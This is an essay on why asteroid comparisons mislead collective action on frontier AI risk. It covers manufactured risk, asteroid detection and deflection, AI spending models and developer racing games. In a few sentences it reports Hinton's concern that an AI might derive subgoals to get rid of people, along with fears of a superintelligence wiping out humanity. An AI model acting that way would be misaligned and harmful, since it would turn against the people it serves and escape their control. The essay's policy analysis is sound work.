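# Why natural-hazard comparisons mislead collective action on AI risk

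## What separates a hazard that arrives from a hazard someone makes?

Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI systems, which can write software, hold a conversation and carry out long tasks. A frontier AI developer is a company or state project that builds them. In late 2026, the leading developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Meta and several Chinese firms also compete. Many researchers, including some employed by these companies, think future systems could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction. People who want governments to take that possibility seriously often compare AI to a natural hazard, commonly an asteroid.

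The physicist Max Tegmark (2023) compared AI to an asteroid in a TIME magazine article, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*. He asked readers to suppose that astronomers had found a large asteroid heading for Earth, and that half of them gave it at least a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. One would expect a mission to deflect it. Tegmark then cited a survey in which half of AI researchers gave AI at least the same chance of causing extinction, and complained that the main responses had been denial, mockery and resignation. The title refers to a 2021 satirical film in which scientists cannot get anyone to act on an object about to destroy the planet.

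Ronald Reagan made a similar point to the United Nations in September 1987, when he spoke of "how quickly our differences worldwide would vanish" if an alien threat came from outside this world (Reagan Library, 1987). He then asked whether an alien force was not already among us, by which he meant war and the threat of war. The comparison is odd because the governments in the hall waged the wars themselves, and much of the speech had dealt with their quarrels over the Persian Gulf, Afghanistan and Nicaragua. The United States and the Soviet Union had by then shared the danger of nuclear war for decades, and their differences had not vanished. That month, they had only agreed in principle to scrap one class of missiles.

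People who compare AI risk to an approaching asteroid or arriving aliens assume that nobody created the danger or profits from it. Everyone would want to stop such a danger, so people would disagree only about whether it is real and how to stop it.

Frontier AI fits this picture badly, and Tegmark's essay is good evidence of that. Tegmark rephrased common excuses for inaction on AI as remarks about the asteroid. One is that we should not deflect it, "because it's valuable". In the film that is a joke about greed, but people hold the same position seriously about AI, and Tegmark granted part of it. He wrote that AI that matched human abilities could bring enormous wealth and power to particular people, companies and governments, and that superintelligence (AI far beyond human level) could have a huge upside if its goals matched ours. He added that commercial and geopolitical pressure made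 it hard for company leaders to slow down, and that "No player can pause alone." No such pressure keeps an asteroid on course. Tegmark ended the essay with humanity racing towards a cliff and observed that going over it benefits nobody. That is true, but it leaves out the many people who profit from AI development before that point.

### Exogenous and self-generated

An exogenous hazard is a danger whose probability does not depend on the ordinary conduct of the people facing it, such as an asteroid on its natural orbit, though they may choose to deflect it. A self-generated risk arises from the activities of some of the parties asked to reduce it. Ignoring an asteroid does not change the odds of an impact, and safety means adding something, such as a telescope or a spacecraft. When the makers of a self-generated risk ignore it, they usually go on making more of it, and safety may require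 them to give something up.

The sociologist Anthony Giddens drew a related distinction in *Risk and Responsibility* (1999). He defined external risk as the risk of events that strike individuals from outside, but happen often enough across a whole population to be broadly predictable, and therefore insurable. His main examples were sickness and unemployment, which he thought the welfare state had developed to deal with. Manufactured risk comes from human development, especially science and technology. People have little historical experience of it, so they can't put reliable probabilities on it. Giddens argued that over the previous fifty years or so, people had come to worry less about what nature could do to them and more about what they had done to nature.

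Giddens's distinction is close to the one between exogenous and self-generated hazards, but it combines where a danger comes from with how well anyone can calculate it. Unemployment counts as external on his account, although employers and governments help cause it. An extinction-sized asteroid clearly comes from outside, but such asteroids strike far too rarely for an insurer to learn from past claims.

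Two of Giddens's observations about manufactured risk carry over to AI. First, people dispute whether such a risk even exists, and whoever raises the alarm and averts the harm may look like a scaremonger afterwards. This is mostly not a problem with asteroids, because astronomers can track them. Second, people and organisations can create a risk without anyone holding any of them specifically accountable, which Giddens called "organised irresponsibility", a phrase he took from the German sociologist Ulrich Beck.

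Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, apply a similar pair of terms to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. They define exogenous risks as shocks that appear external to existing institutions, and endogenous risks as those that arise from the internal dynamics and unresolved tensions of human societies. They conclude that AGI is endogenous for civilisation as a whole, because people build it from their own data and for their own purposes, though a particular firm or state may experience it as a sudden outside shock. They consider the exogenous picture incomplete rather than mistaken.

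Sornette and colleagues also argue that the main danger is the speeding up of conflicts people already have, and that AGI need not introduce new ones. Readers need not accept this part of their argument. Geoffrey Hinton, who did pioneering work on neural networks, fears a new conflict. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his remark that an AI might, with no bad actor involved, derive subgoals that "cause it to want to get rid of people". That risk would still be self-generated, because somebody would have had to build the system first.

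The catastrophes that people fear from frontier AI include misuse as well as this sort of loss of control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned of both AI-assisted biological weapons and a superintelligence that wipes out humanity (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). Estimates of the odds vary widely. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, cites that figure but is unpersuaded, and is more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill others. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and treats the extinction story as one that the AI industry has imposed on the public. A company creates the danger from its product whether the odds are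 one in ten or one in a thousand, so the risk is still self-generated if the sceptics are right about the number, as they may well be.

### Who pays for the danger and who gains

Economists call a benefit a public good when nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. A global public good meets the same conditions among countries. Protection from an asteroid is a clear example, because whoever deflects it saves everyone, including the countries that paid nothing. Each country therefore has some temptation to let another pay. An externality, such as factory smoke, is a harm or benefit to people other than the one whose activity causes it.

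Some invented figures show how an externality affects decisions about risk. Suppose that releasing a new system would earn a company $1 billion and add a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing the world $10 trillion. The expected cost is $10 billion, ten times the profit, so the release would be bad for the world as a whole. But if the company and its owners would bear only 1% of the damage, their own expected loss is $100 million, a tenth of what they would earn. In an extinction, the company's managers would die along with everyone else, which gives them a strong reason for care that the factory owner lacks. Even so, they would be weighing their own lives against their own gains, and would count the other eight billion lives only if they chose to.

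Safety from asteroids and safety from frontier AI are both global public goods, but only AI risk is also an externality. Deflecting an asteroid requires someone to pay for a spacecraft, while reducing a risk from AI may require someone to forgo a sale.

### From asteroids to AI

Most large dangers lie somewhere between the wholly external and the wholly self-made. The table sets six of them out, roughly in that order.

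| Hazard | Where the danger comes from | Who gains from the activity behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid on its natural orbit | Nobody's conduct | Nobody |
| Natural pandemic | A germ that crosses from animals; farming, wildlife trade and travel raise the odds and speed the spread | Farmers, traders and travellers, each a little |
| Climate change | Emissions from almost every economy | Almost everyone, fossil-fuel producers most |
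| Engineered pandemic | A laboratory accident or a deliberate release | Researchers, or states and groups that want a weapon |
| Nuclear war | The arsenals of nine states | Governments that rely on the weapons for deterrence |
| Frontier AI | A small number of developers | Developers, investors, customers and host governments |

The order of the last four is debatable, since none of them would exist without human activity. They differ more in how many actors create the danger and what those actors gain from it. Frontier AI resembles nuclear weapons in the number of its makers, but its economics are closer to those of climate change, because the harm would be a by-product of something people want to buy. Unlike a warhead, an AI system may also derive subgoals. If Hinton is right, a system that began as a product could end up behaving like the invader in Reagan's speech, which is presumably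 why people keep comparing AI to aliens. The title of Constantin (2026), *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, quotes what Hinton said in October 2026 when he joined 400 scientists who wanted a global body to contain AI. Unlike Reagan's aliens, which came from outside this world, the ones Hinton describes are made by people.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released the best-known public warning about AI extinction, a single sentence for experts and public figures to sign. The *Statement on AI Risk* says that lowering the odds of extinction by AI should be "a global priority", alongside two other threats to whole societies, pandemics and nuclear war. It does not mention asteroids. Pandemics and nuclear war are far apart in the table, and Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, used them to make different points in the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*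 (2023). He used pandemics to illustrate unreadiness, saying that the public had paid them no attention before Covid and that he wanted institutions in place before AI caught people off guard in the same way. He used nuclear war to illustrate responsibility and restraint. He called for the conversations that nuclear scientists were having before the atomic bomb existed, and held that the world had since cooperated successfully to reduce the nuclear risk.

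The nuclear comparison is much better than the asteroid one, because it concerns a danger that governments built and could decline to build. But the sentence doesn't say who should mitigate the risk from AI or who is causing it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei all signed (Meta's leaders did not). A reader who knew nothing else might have thought they were reporting a danger they had only observed, when they were running the companies that build the systems. The Center wanted a short text that would make it easier to voice concern at all, and a sentence that assigned duties would probably have lost it some of those signatures. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) does identify who is causing the risk. This introduction to the subject from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing critic of the race to build such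 systems, says that research labs are "currently building tech that is likely to cause human extinction".

### External to whom?

Hinton's "we" includes too many people, as does the "we" in Giddens's remark about what we have done to nature. Very few people are creating frontier AI, and most of humanity has no say in whether they continue. Beck made this point about risk in general in *Critical Theory of World Risk Society*, where he wrote that risk "defines a social relation" between at least two parties, one that makes the decision and another that may have to live with the result.

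The same risk can be self-generated for one party and external for another. OpenAI can choose whether to train its next model. A nurse in Montevideo cannot affect that choice, and the government of Uruguay cannot affect it to any useful degree, so their conduct has about as little effect on the probability of an AI catastrophe as on the probability of an asteroid impact. The United States government is in between, because it builds none of the leading commercial systems but has legal power over the companies that do. Employees are also in an awkward position. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Franzen reported him saying that both companies were "gambling with our lives", a phrase that covers both the companies creating the risk and the people exposed to it.

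The asteroid comparison captures the nurse's feeling of waiting for something one did not start and cannot stop alone, but it is wrong about the remedy. People can, at least in principle, sue a company, tax it, or vote for a government that will make it apply for a licence, and they can do none of this to an asteroid.

The comparison is still useful for showing that people do not normally demand certainty before they act against extinction. Someone who would fund a mission to deflect an asteroid with a 10% chance of impact, but would do nothing about a 10% risk from AI, should explain the difference. One explanation is that astronomers calculate the chance of an impact from a measured orbit, while the AI researchers in Tegmark's survey were making judgements about machines that did not yet exist. I doubt that would satisfy Tegmark, and it should not wholly satisfy anyone, because a poorly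 measured danger may as easily be larger than the estimate as smaller.

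## How is the threat from asteroids handled, and who pays?

Tegmark assumed that a large asteroid with a 10% chance of wiping out humanity would prompt a mission to deflect it. Astronomers know of no such asteroid, so the assumption is untested. Governments do run a small planetary defence effort, and a smaller asteroid gave them reason to use much of it in 2025.

### Finding an asteroid and working out its path

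In 2005 the US Congress ordered NASA to find and track, by 2020, at least 90% of near-Earth objects measuring 140 metres or more. Any one of these could devastate thousands of square kilometres. Congress provided little money at first, and NASA missed the deadline. Koplow (2024), in *Planetary Defense*, put the total at about 25,000, of which astronomers had found about 43%. They had found a much larger share of the asteroids at least a kilometre across, which could cause a global catastrophe. They knew of 854 and suspected that dozens more remained. Small asteroids still arrive undetected, like the one about 18 metres wide that exploded near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 and injured 1,500 people. NASA plans to launch a space telescope built for the search, the Near-Earth Object Surveyor, in 2027.

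After a telescope detects an asteroid, astronomers fit an orbit to its measured positions and project the orbit forward. The fit is imprecise at first, so for any future date they get a long, thin region of space where the asteroid might be. The chance of an impact is roughly the share of that region that Earth covers. More observations shrink the region. As long as Earth stays inside, it covers a larger share and the odds rise, even though the asteroid's path hasn't changed. If Earth ends up outside the region, the odds fall to zero.

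The odds for the asteroid 2024 YR4 rose and fell in this way. Astronomers discovered it just after Christmas 2024, when it was already moving away from Earth. On 27 January 2025 they put its chance of hitting Earth in December 2032 above 1%, the threshold for a formal warning. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and astronomers, notified the UN's space office. This was the first notice under a procedure more than ten years old, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). The odds peaked at 3.1% in mid-February, and astronomers ruled out an impact before the end of the month.

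Astronomers then found a 4.3% chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon, which worried them because the debris could have damaged satellites (Scientific American, *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all*, 2026). By then the asteroid was too faint for any telescope except the James Webb Space Telescope, which picked it up again in February 2026. The new measurements almost doubled the observation period, enough to show that the asteroid would miss the Moon too (NASA, 2026). *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) gives its diameter as about 61 metres and rules out an impact on Earth or the Moon for at least a century. The asteroid that caused the first formal warning was less than half the size that Congress had told NASA to look for, though it could have wrecked a city.

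Nothing anyone did during those weeks changed 2024 YR4's path, so the estimated odds of an impact changed only because astronomers learned more. An estimate of the risk from AI can change because researchers have learned more, but it can also change because a company has trained a new model.

### Pushing it away

The only deflection method anyone has tried is hitting the asteroid with a spacecraft. The push is tiny, so its effect has to build up over time. If a collision changes an asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second, after ten years the asteroid will be roughly 3,000 kilometres, or about half of Earth's radius, from where it would otherwise have been (ignoring the finer points of orbits). After one year the gap is only 300 kilometres, so acting with ten times as much notice has the same effect as pushing ten times as hard.

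NASA tested asteroid deflection on 26 September 2022, when its Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) flew a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 151 metres wide that orbits a larger one called Didymos. Each orbit had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes. The collision shortened it by about 32 minutes, more than most forecasters had predicted.

The European Space Agency's follow-up mission, Hera, has now reached the two asteroids, and its first detailed pictures were released on 25 November 2026 (The Planetary Society, *Hera's first close-up images of Didymos and Dimorphos*). They show that DART turned one whole face of Dimorphos into a flattened crater. Greenwood (2026), in *First Images Reveal Results of NASA's Asteroid-Smashing Mission*, reports that the asteroid is also tumbling and that hundreds of boulders are orbiting the pair. These details matter because the rock that flew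 off Dimorphos gave it an extra push, and researchers need to know how much of that push depended on its composition before they can predict what a similar collision would do to a different asteroid. Hera should release two small satellites in January 2027, partly to study the interior.

Even a reliable version of DART would have limited uses. Koplow thought it could work only on asteroids up to a few hundred metres across, and only with plenty of warning. DART took about seven years from first funding to impact, and its target posed no danger. Experts considered eight years too short to prepare a deflection mission for 2024 YR4. When that asteroid seemed to threaten the Moon, the remaining options were to break it up with a spacecraft, vaporise it with a nuclear device or let it hit.

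### How much would it be worth spending on AI?

Planetary defence has a real budget, which can be compared with what people say they would pay to avoid extinction. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) worked out what they ought to pay to reduce the risk from AI. He started from Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of roughly 0.3% in the United States. Americans responded by cutting back their economic activity, at a cost of nearly 4% of gross domestic product (GDP). Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous over the next decade, so Jones suggested that spending a comparable sum might be justified.

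He conceded that few people think 4% was the ideal response to Covid, and rested more weight on the value of a statistical life. This is the figure that regulators use to decide how much it is worth spending to prevent one death, and in the United States it is about $10 million. On that basis, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger lies ten or twenty years off, that comes to between 5% and 10% of income every year. But it assumes that the money removes the whole risk, so Jones had to allow for spending that only partly works. His basic formula is

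s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where s is the share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk, δ is the risk of extinction, and v is the value of a person's remaining life divided by their yearly consumption. The remaining term, η, measures how well the spending works, as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for v, the right-hand side comes to 1.8%, so the best share is just under 1.8% of GDP.

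Jones then built a fuller model in which the benefit of extra spending diminishes. He ran it ten million times with different assumptions, drawing the risk of extinction from between 0% and 2%. In 65% of the runs it was best to spend at least 1% of GDP a year, and the average across all runs was 8.1%, without counting the welfare of future generations. In nearly all the rest (33% of runs), the best amount was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. These percentages depend heavily on the ranges that Jones chose. Because nobody has good evidence about how effective the spending would be, he let its effectiveness range from useless to almost perfect. Still, 1% of American GDP is nearly $300 billion a year, and only very pessimistic assumptions would make a few hundred million the right amount.

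Jones's model has no AI developers. It assumes that AI will be developed, fixes the risk that would exist if nobody spent anything, and lets a single decision-maker, representing all of society, spend money to reduce it. Nobody in the model can raise the risk by training a larger system or lower it by waiting. Jones rightly observed that the same framework would work for asteroids, but this is a problem for applying it to AI, where developers' choices affect the risk. One could count the income developers give up by slowing down as spending, much as the Covid figure consists of business that people did without. Even then, the model's single decision-maker would bear both the cost and the danger, whereas in reality a company can keep the income and leave most of the danger to others. Jones acknowledged this at the end, pointing to the "huge externalities" of what AI labs do and asking whether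 governments should tax the chips and use the money for safety research.

### What people pay to avoid asteroids

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones, accepted that society should invest much more in reducing the danger but doubted that Jones's benchmarks, car safety and Covid, predict what it will do. Neither threatens extinction, and people who take precautions against them get much of the benefit themselves. Those who stayed at home during the pandemic lowered their own risk most, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. Asteroid defence is a global public good, as preventing an extinction by AI would be, so Chevalier looked at asteroid spending instead.

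She assumed a yearly chance of 1 in 700,000 for an impact that could bring down civilisation, and 1 in 20,000 for one that would cause mass casualties locally. The United States covers about 2% of Earth's surface, so she counted 2% of the local impacts, which brought the total yearly risk to the country to about 2.4 in a million. She guessed that NASA's work since 2015 had permanently halved this risk. Over ten years, that is a reduction of 12 in a million, or about 4,000 expected deaths avoided among 340 million Americans. She put the cost, generously, at $3 billion, or roughly $0.75 million per life. Jones used $7.5 million per life for this purpose. He had reduced it from $10 million because the danger lies a decade away and people will have fewer years left to lose.

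Chevalier called this a rough guess and gave several reasons why the true figure could be higher. Her method assumes that each extra dollar buys as much safety as the last. DART may have gone better than its planners expected, so they may have been willing to pay more per life saved than her figure suggests. Watching the sky for asteroids will also keep costing money. She thought spending would still look low after accounting for these factors.

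Her arithmetic has two weaker points. It treats a local impact on American soil as if it killed every American, but leaving out local impacts only raises the figure to about $1.2 million per life. It also relies on a guess that NASA halved the risk, which matters far more. If the reduction were only 5%, the cost per life would be about $7.5 million and the gap with Jones would disappear. A 5% reduction is not absurd, because a collision like DART's could not deflect the kilometre-wide asteroids that account for much of the risk. The missed target of 2005 is better evidence of underfunding, because Congress set that target and then did not fund it.

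Voters do not seem to be the obstacle. Chevalier cited a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 60% of American adults called asteroid defence a top priority for NASA and only 9% opposed it. She suggested that people may find it hard to judge whether a government is spending enough on something so unlikely, or may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of all the deaths. She estimated that the United States spent less than $2 billion on planetary defence from 2015 to 2024, and about $300 million in 2025. Europe spent roughly $398 million on Hera over several years. No other country spent a meaningful amount, though China was already preparing its own deflection test.

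The world therefore relies on two space agencies. That can be enough, since one capable country can protect everyone. Wiener and Hamilton suggest in *Interplanetary Risk Regulation* that self-protection and prestige may be sufficient reason for a country to do so.

Chevalier argued that AI would be harder in this respect. If rich countries paid for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, other countries could use the results for free, much as they do with asteroid defence. But if the United States limited its own AI development, other countries might speed theirs up, especially poorer ones that need the income more, and so raise the risk that the limits were meant to lower. Asteroid defence has no such effect, because asteroids do not react to it. Chevalier raised this possibility only briefly and did not model it. The worry applies mainly to a handful of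 rivals, since most poor countries have neither the chips nor the engineers to build a frontier system.

### The deflection dilemma

In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that a technology that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. Many more asteroids pass close to Earth than hit it, and a small change in speed might turn a near miss into an impact. Wiener and Hamilton point out that this could happen through malice or carelessness, for instance if a company moved an asteroid to mine it, and that such impacts could be much more frequent than natural ones.

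The natural risk from asteroids is so low that even unlikely misuse of deflection technology could exceed it. Suppose countries learned to steer very large asteroids and so removed the whole natural risk of a civilisation-ending impact, which is 1 in 700,000 a year, but there was now a 1-in-100,000 chance each year that somebody would cause one. The yearly risk of such an impact would be seven times higher than before.

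A deliberate asteroid attack is implausible at present. The attacker would have to steer a huge rock with great accuracy, probably for years and in view of the world's astronomers, and any state capable of that could destroy a city much faster with a missile. A failed deflection is more plausible. Suppose an asteroid is heading for one country, and a second country tries to push it off course. The push gradually moves the predicted point of impact across the Earth's surface until the asteroid is on course to miss. If the mission fails partway, the asteroid could hit a third country that was in no danger until another government intervened.

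Wiener and Hamilton explain that a state whose attempt to deflect an asteroid fell short would be liable for the damage on the ground, whether or not it was at fault. No state has to share what it knows about a coming impact or help another state prevent one, so a government whose country was not in the asteroid's path might be safest doing nothing. They think this liability could discourage states from attempting rescues as well as from acting recklessly.

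Nuclear deflection brings the danger from other governments back more directly. If an asteroid was large or the warning short, the best hope might be to set off a nuclear device a little way from it. The heat would vaporise part of the surface, and the escaping vapour would push the asteroid the other way. Nobody has tested this, and Koplow explains why it would be legally difficult even to try:

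- The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans nuclear weapon tests and "any other nuclear explosion" in outer space, whatever the purpose.
- The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans countries from placing nuclear weapons in orbit or stationing them in space. It does not ban flying one through space, and lawyers disagree about whether a device meant to save the planet is a weapon at all.
- The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars nuclear states from handing control of a device to anyone else, which would complicate a joint mission.

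Koplow would prefer the UN Security Council to authorise a mission and override the treaties, but any of the five permanent members could veto that. In *Planetary Defense*, an earlier article with the same main title as Koplow's, Green concludes that nuclear deflection is currently probably unlawful, though not self-evidently so, and proposes a narrow exception under a new international body.

Governments signed these treaties because they feared one another's weapons, and that fear would still be reasonable if an asteroid were approaching. A state could use planetary defence as a pretext to keep or develop warheads, and Koplow notes that opponents of nuclear abolition already cite asteroids as a reason to keep some. So even the standard example of an external hazard is underfunded, and it becomes partly human-made once people can steer asteroids. An important difference from frontier AI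 is that nobody yet makes money from moving asteroids.

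## How do incentives change when the players create the danger?

Asteroid defence may be short of money, but a single rich country has enough reason to pay for it. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorted global public goods such as this by whose effort determines how much of the good the world gets, and concluded that only some need enforceable agreements. AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, reprinted his scheme. The table gives a shortened version.

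| Type | What determines the supply | Some of Barrett's examples | Is enforcing an agreement hard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best effort by one country or group | Asteroid defence, knowledge, stopping an outbreak at its source | Not normally |
| Weakest link | The effort of whoever does least | Eradicating a disease, securing nuclear materials | Yes, unless countries only need to coordinate |
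| Aggregate effort | The sum of everyone's efforts | Slowing climate change, protecting the ozone layer | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Not using nuclear weapons, bans on nuclear testing and biotechnology research | Yes |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for time, oil tankers and cars | No, but enough countries must take part |

Asteroid defence rarely needs enforcement because the country that supplies it, such as the United States, wants to protect itself, though other countries may argue about who pays. Eradicating polio is harder, since one country that gives up on vaccination can keep the virus alive for all the others. Anomaly (2009), in a review of Barrett's book, noted that this gives every country a reason to help failing states. Slowing climate change depends on countries' combined efforts, so it would make almost no difference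 if Monaco did nothing. Mutual restraint takes little money, and Barrett saw no need for countries to share the cost. The difficulty is that a country may badly want to do what it has promised not to do.

Anomaly liked the scheme but thought Barrett applied it too broadly, for instance by counting bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as public goods. In Anomaly's view, everyone should be able to recognise a public good as a benefit, whatever their moral commitments, and it was unclear how many people wanted those bans. The objection also applies to AI. Everyone can recognise preventing human extinction as a benefit, but a halt to frontier AI development is a benefit only if the danger outweighs what people lose by waiting, which might include new medicines. People who think the danger is small will therefore not regard a halt as a good.

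### Where AI safety fits

AI Impacts applied the scheme to superintelligence in 2016, assuming that governments would lead its development. It classed the technical work of making such a system safe as a single best effort, like asteroid defence, and expected some country to attempt it seriously if there were no race. It also identified a problem of mutual restraint, in which governments would have to refrain from using a superintelligence to benefit only their own country or political allies. Fear that a rival would use it this way could start a race in which countries might put speed before safety. AI Impacts saw a hopeful precedent in the taboo on using nuclear weapons, which has held since 1945 although breaking it would sometimes have brought a military advantage.

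Surprisingly, AI Impacts put nothing under "weakest link". If one company found a reliable way to align AI systems and published it, everyone could use it. But the method might slow a system down or use a lot of computing power, so a developer in a hurry could leave it out, and the world would then be only as safe as its least careful developer.

AI safety mixes at least three of Barrett's types. Alignment research is a single-best-effort problem, getting every developer to use the results is a weakest-link problem, and not building a system that nobody can control requires mutual restraint. The research should be the easiest of the three, because a company can do it without giving up its product. Even so, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that safety may be underfunded by default because it is a public good, and proposes an international project to fund it jointly.

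### One example in three versions

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. It has five players, who care only about their own expected gains and losses.

In a simple example, an asteroid threatens five states, each with an expected loss of 10 from an impact, and deflecting it costs 4. Each state would prefer that another paid, so they may waste time haggling. But a state that expects no help still does better by acting than by waiting, because it pays 4 to avoid a loss of 10 and comes out 6 ahead.

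Five AI developers now take the place of the states. Each gains 8 if it races, meaning it builds as fast as it can, and 0 if it holds back. Each developer that races adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe in which all five would lose 100 each. Racing therefore adds 5 to a developer's own expected losses, leaving it with a net gain of 3. This is true however many others race, because it faces the risk from them either way. So all five race, the chance of catastrophe reaches 25%, and each ends up with 8 − 25 = −17, when each would have had 0 if they had all held back.

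This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but all do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The name comes from a story about two suspects, questioned separately, who must each choose whether to betray the other or keep quiet.

In the last version, the gain from racing is still 8 and the loss from catastrophe is still 100, but the chance of catastrophe is 25% if anyone races, however many do. If the other four developers hold back, one that races alone creates the whole risk and drops from 0 to −17. If another developer is already racing, the risk is 25% either way, so a developer gets −25 by holding back and −17 by racing. Everyone holding back is therefore stable, and so is everyone racing. Game theorists call this an assurance game,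 or stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the others will and to defect if they won't.

The table gives one developer's payoff in both versions of the race.

| Rivals racing | Risks add up: hold back | Risks add up: race | Fixed risk: hold back | Fixed risk: race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −17 |
| 1 | −5 | −2 | −25 | −17 |
| 2 | −10 | −7 | −25 | −17 |
| 3 | −15 | −12 | −25 | −17 |
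| 4 | −20 | −17 | −25 | −17 |

The group's best and worst outcomes are the same in both versions. Each developer gets 0 if all five hold back and −17 if all five race. Someone who knew only those two outcomes could not tell which game the developers were in.

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, described something close to the fixed-risk version in TIME in 2023. She thought AI was less like an arms race than like a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully. A sprint might break the ice and drown them all, but one person reasons that Bob may be about to sprint anyway and would be clumsier. One sprinter is enough to break the ice, so running first gains nothing if everyone else would have walked.

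In Grace's crowd, the walkers reach the riches too, whereas a developer that holds back in the five-developer example gets nothing. If careful development earned, say, 6 and racing earned 8, racing would bring only 2 more. Even the developers whose risks add up would then hold back, because that gain is smaller than the 5 each would lose by racing. The amount developers give up by being careful may therefore matter as much as the danger of carelessness.

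In the fixed-risk version, whether a developer should hold back depends on how much it trusts its four rivals. If it races, it ends up at −17 whatever they do. If it holds back, it ends up at 0 if all four also hold back and at −25 otherwise. It should therefore hold back if it thinks there is more than a 32% chance that all four will. If the rivals decide independently, each must be about 75% likely to hold back for that chance to reach 32%. With more rivals, each would have to be even more likely to hold back.

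### What would change the choice

When the risks add up, a simple condition says whether the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Let b be the private gain from racing, p the risk that each racer adds, L the loss that each developer would suffer in a catastrophe, and N the number of developers. The dilemma holds when

pL < b < NpL

The left half of the inequality means each developer benefits from racing, because its gain exceeds its own loss from the risk it adds. The right half means the developers would all do better if none raced. Both conditions hold in the example, where 5 < 8 < 25. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) uses a more general form of these conditions to describe coordination failures from overfishing to bank runs, and notes that when players are identical, both are necessary for a single, bad equilibrium.

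A penalty can remove the incentive to race. A developer gets b − pL, or 3, more by racing than by holding back, so any penalty above 3 makes holding back the better choice. With a fine of 4, racing leaves a developer 1 worse off than holding back. Nobody races, so nobody pays the fine, and each developer gets 0 instead of −17. Selfish developers should therefore welcome a fine that applies to all of them. The ozone treaty used trade penalties in a similar way.

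An agreement can also work when some developers don't join. Suppose that only two of the five developers sign a binding pact to hold back. The risk falls to 15% and each signatory ends up at −15, which is better than the −17 it would get if all five raced. The three that keep racing do much better, at −7, so each developer would rather stay out and let two others sign. A developer that held back alone would end up at −20.

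A larger loss has the same effect as a penalty. Once L passes 160, the risk that a developer adds by racing raises its own expected loss by more than the 8 it gains. At an L of 200, the increase is 10. Restraint is then in the developer's own interest whatever the others do, so no treaty is needed. This is why frightening developers might work. But L includes only the loss that a developer counts as its own, so harm to the rest of the world doesn't affect the calculation.

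The right half of the condition also ignores everyone outside the race. If the gain from racing were 30, everyone else would face a 25% chance of catastrophe and get none of the profit, but five racing developers would each end up 5 ahead and have no dilemma. Game theorists call such a game Deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs of this kind. With no risk of disaster, two players who always choose the unsafe option expect to earn 68 each, compared with 59 if both always choose the safe one. The game becomes a dilemma only when the risk of losing everything passes about 13%.

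In the fixed-risk version, only a penalty above 8 would rule out universal racing. Once everyone is holding back, no penalty is needed to keep them doing so.

### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

Frontier developers gain from racing, partly at their rivals' expense. Suppose the gain of 8 in the example consists of customers, with each racer taking 2 from each of the other four developers. Racing still beats holding back by 3, so the incentive to race is just as strong. But when all five race, the customers each one gains and loses cancel out, and each developer ends up at −25 instead of −17.

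In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) tried to estimate how much of the problem comes from this kind of competition. In Gan's model, three companies take AI from being able to automate the engineering behind AI systems to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its systems more capable. A catastrophe from any company's system ruins all three, but each company counts only a third of the danger it adds. When they race, they finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. At the pace that would best serve their joint interests, they finish in 69 months, with a 6% chance.

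Gan then removed each cause of the race separately. If the companies no longer compete for a commercial prize but still ignore most of the danger they add, the chance of catastrophe falls to 12%. If they still compete for the prize but count all of that danger, it falls to 33%. The full race therefore requires both causes. The size of the effects depends on assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest to make the model reproduce that race. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest explains less of the gap. The model is more useful for showing how the two causes multiply each other's effects than for predicting how dangerous a race would be.

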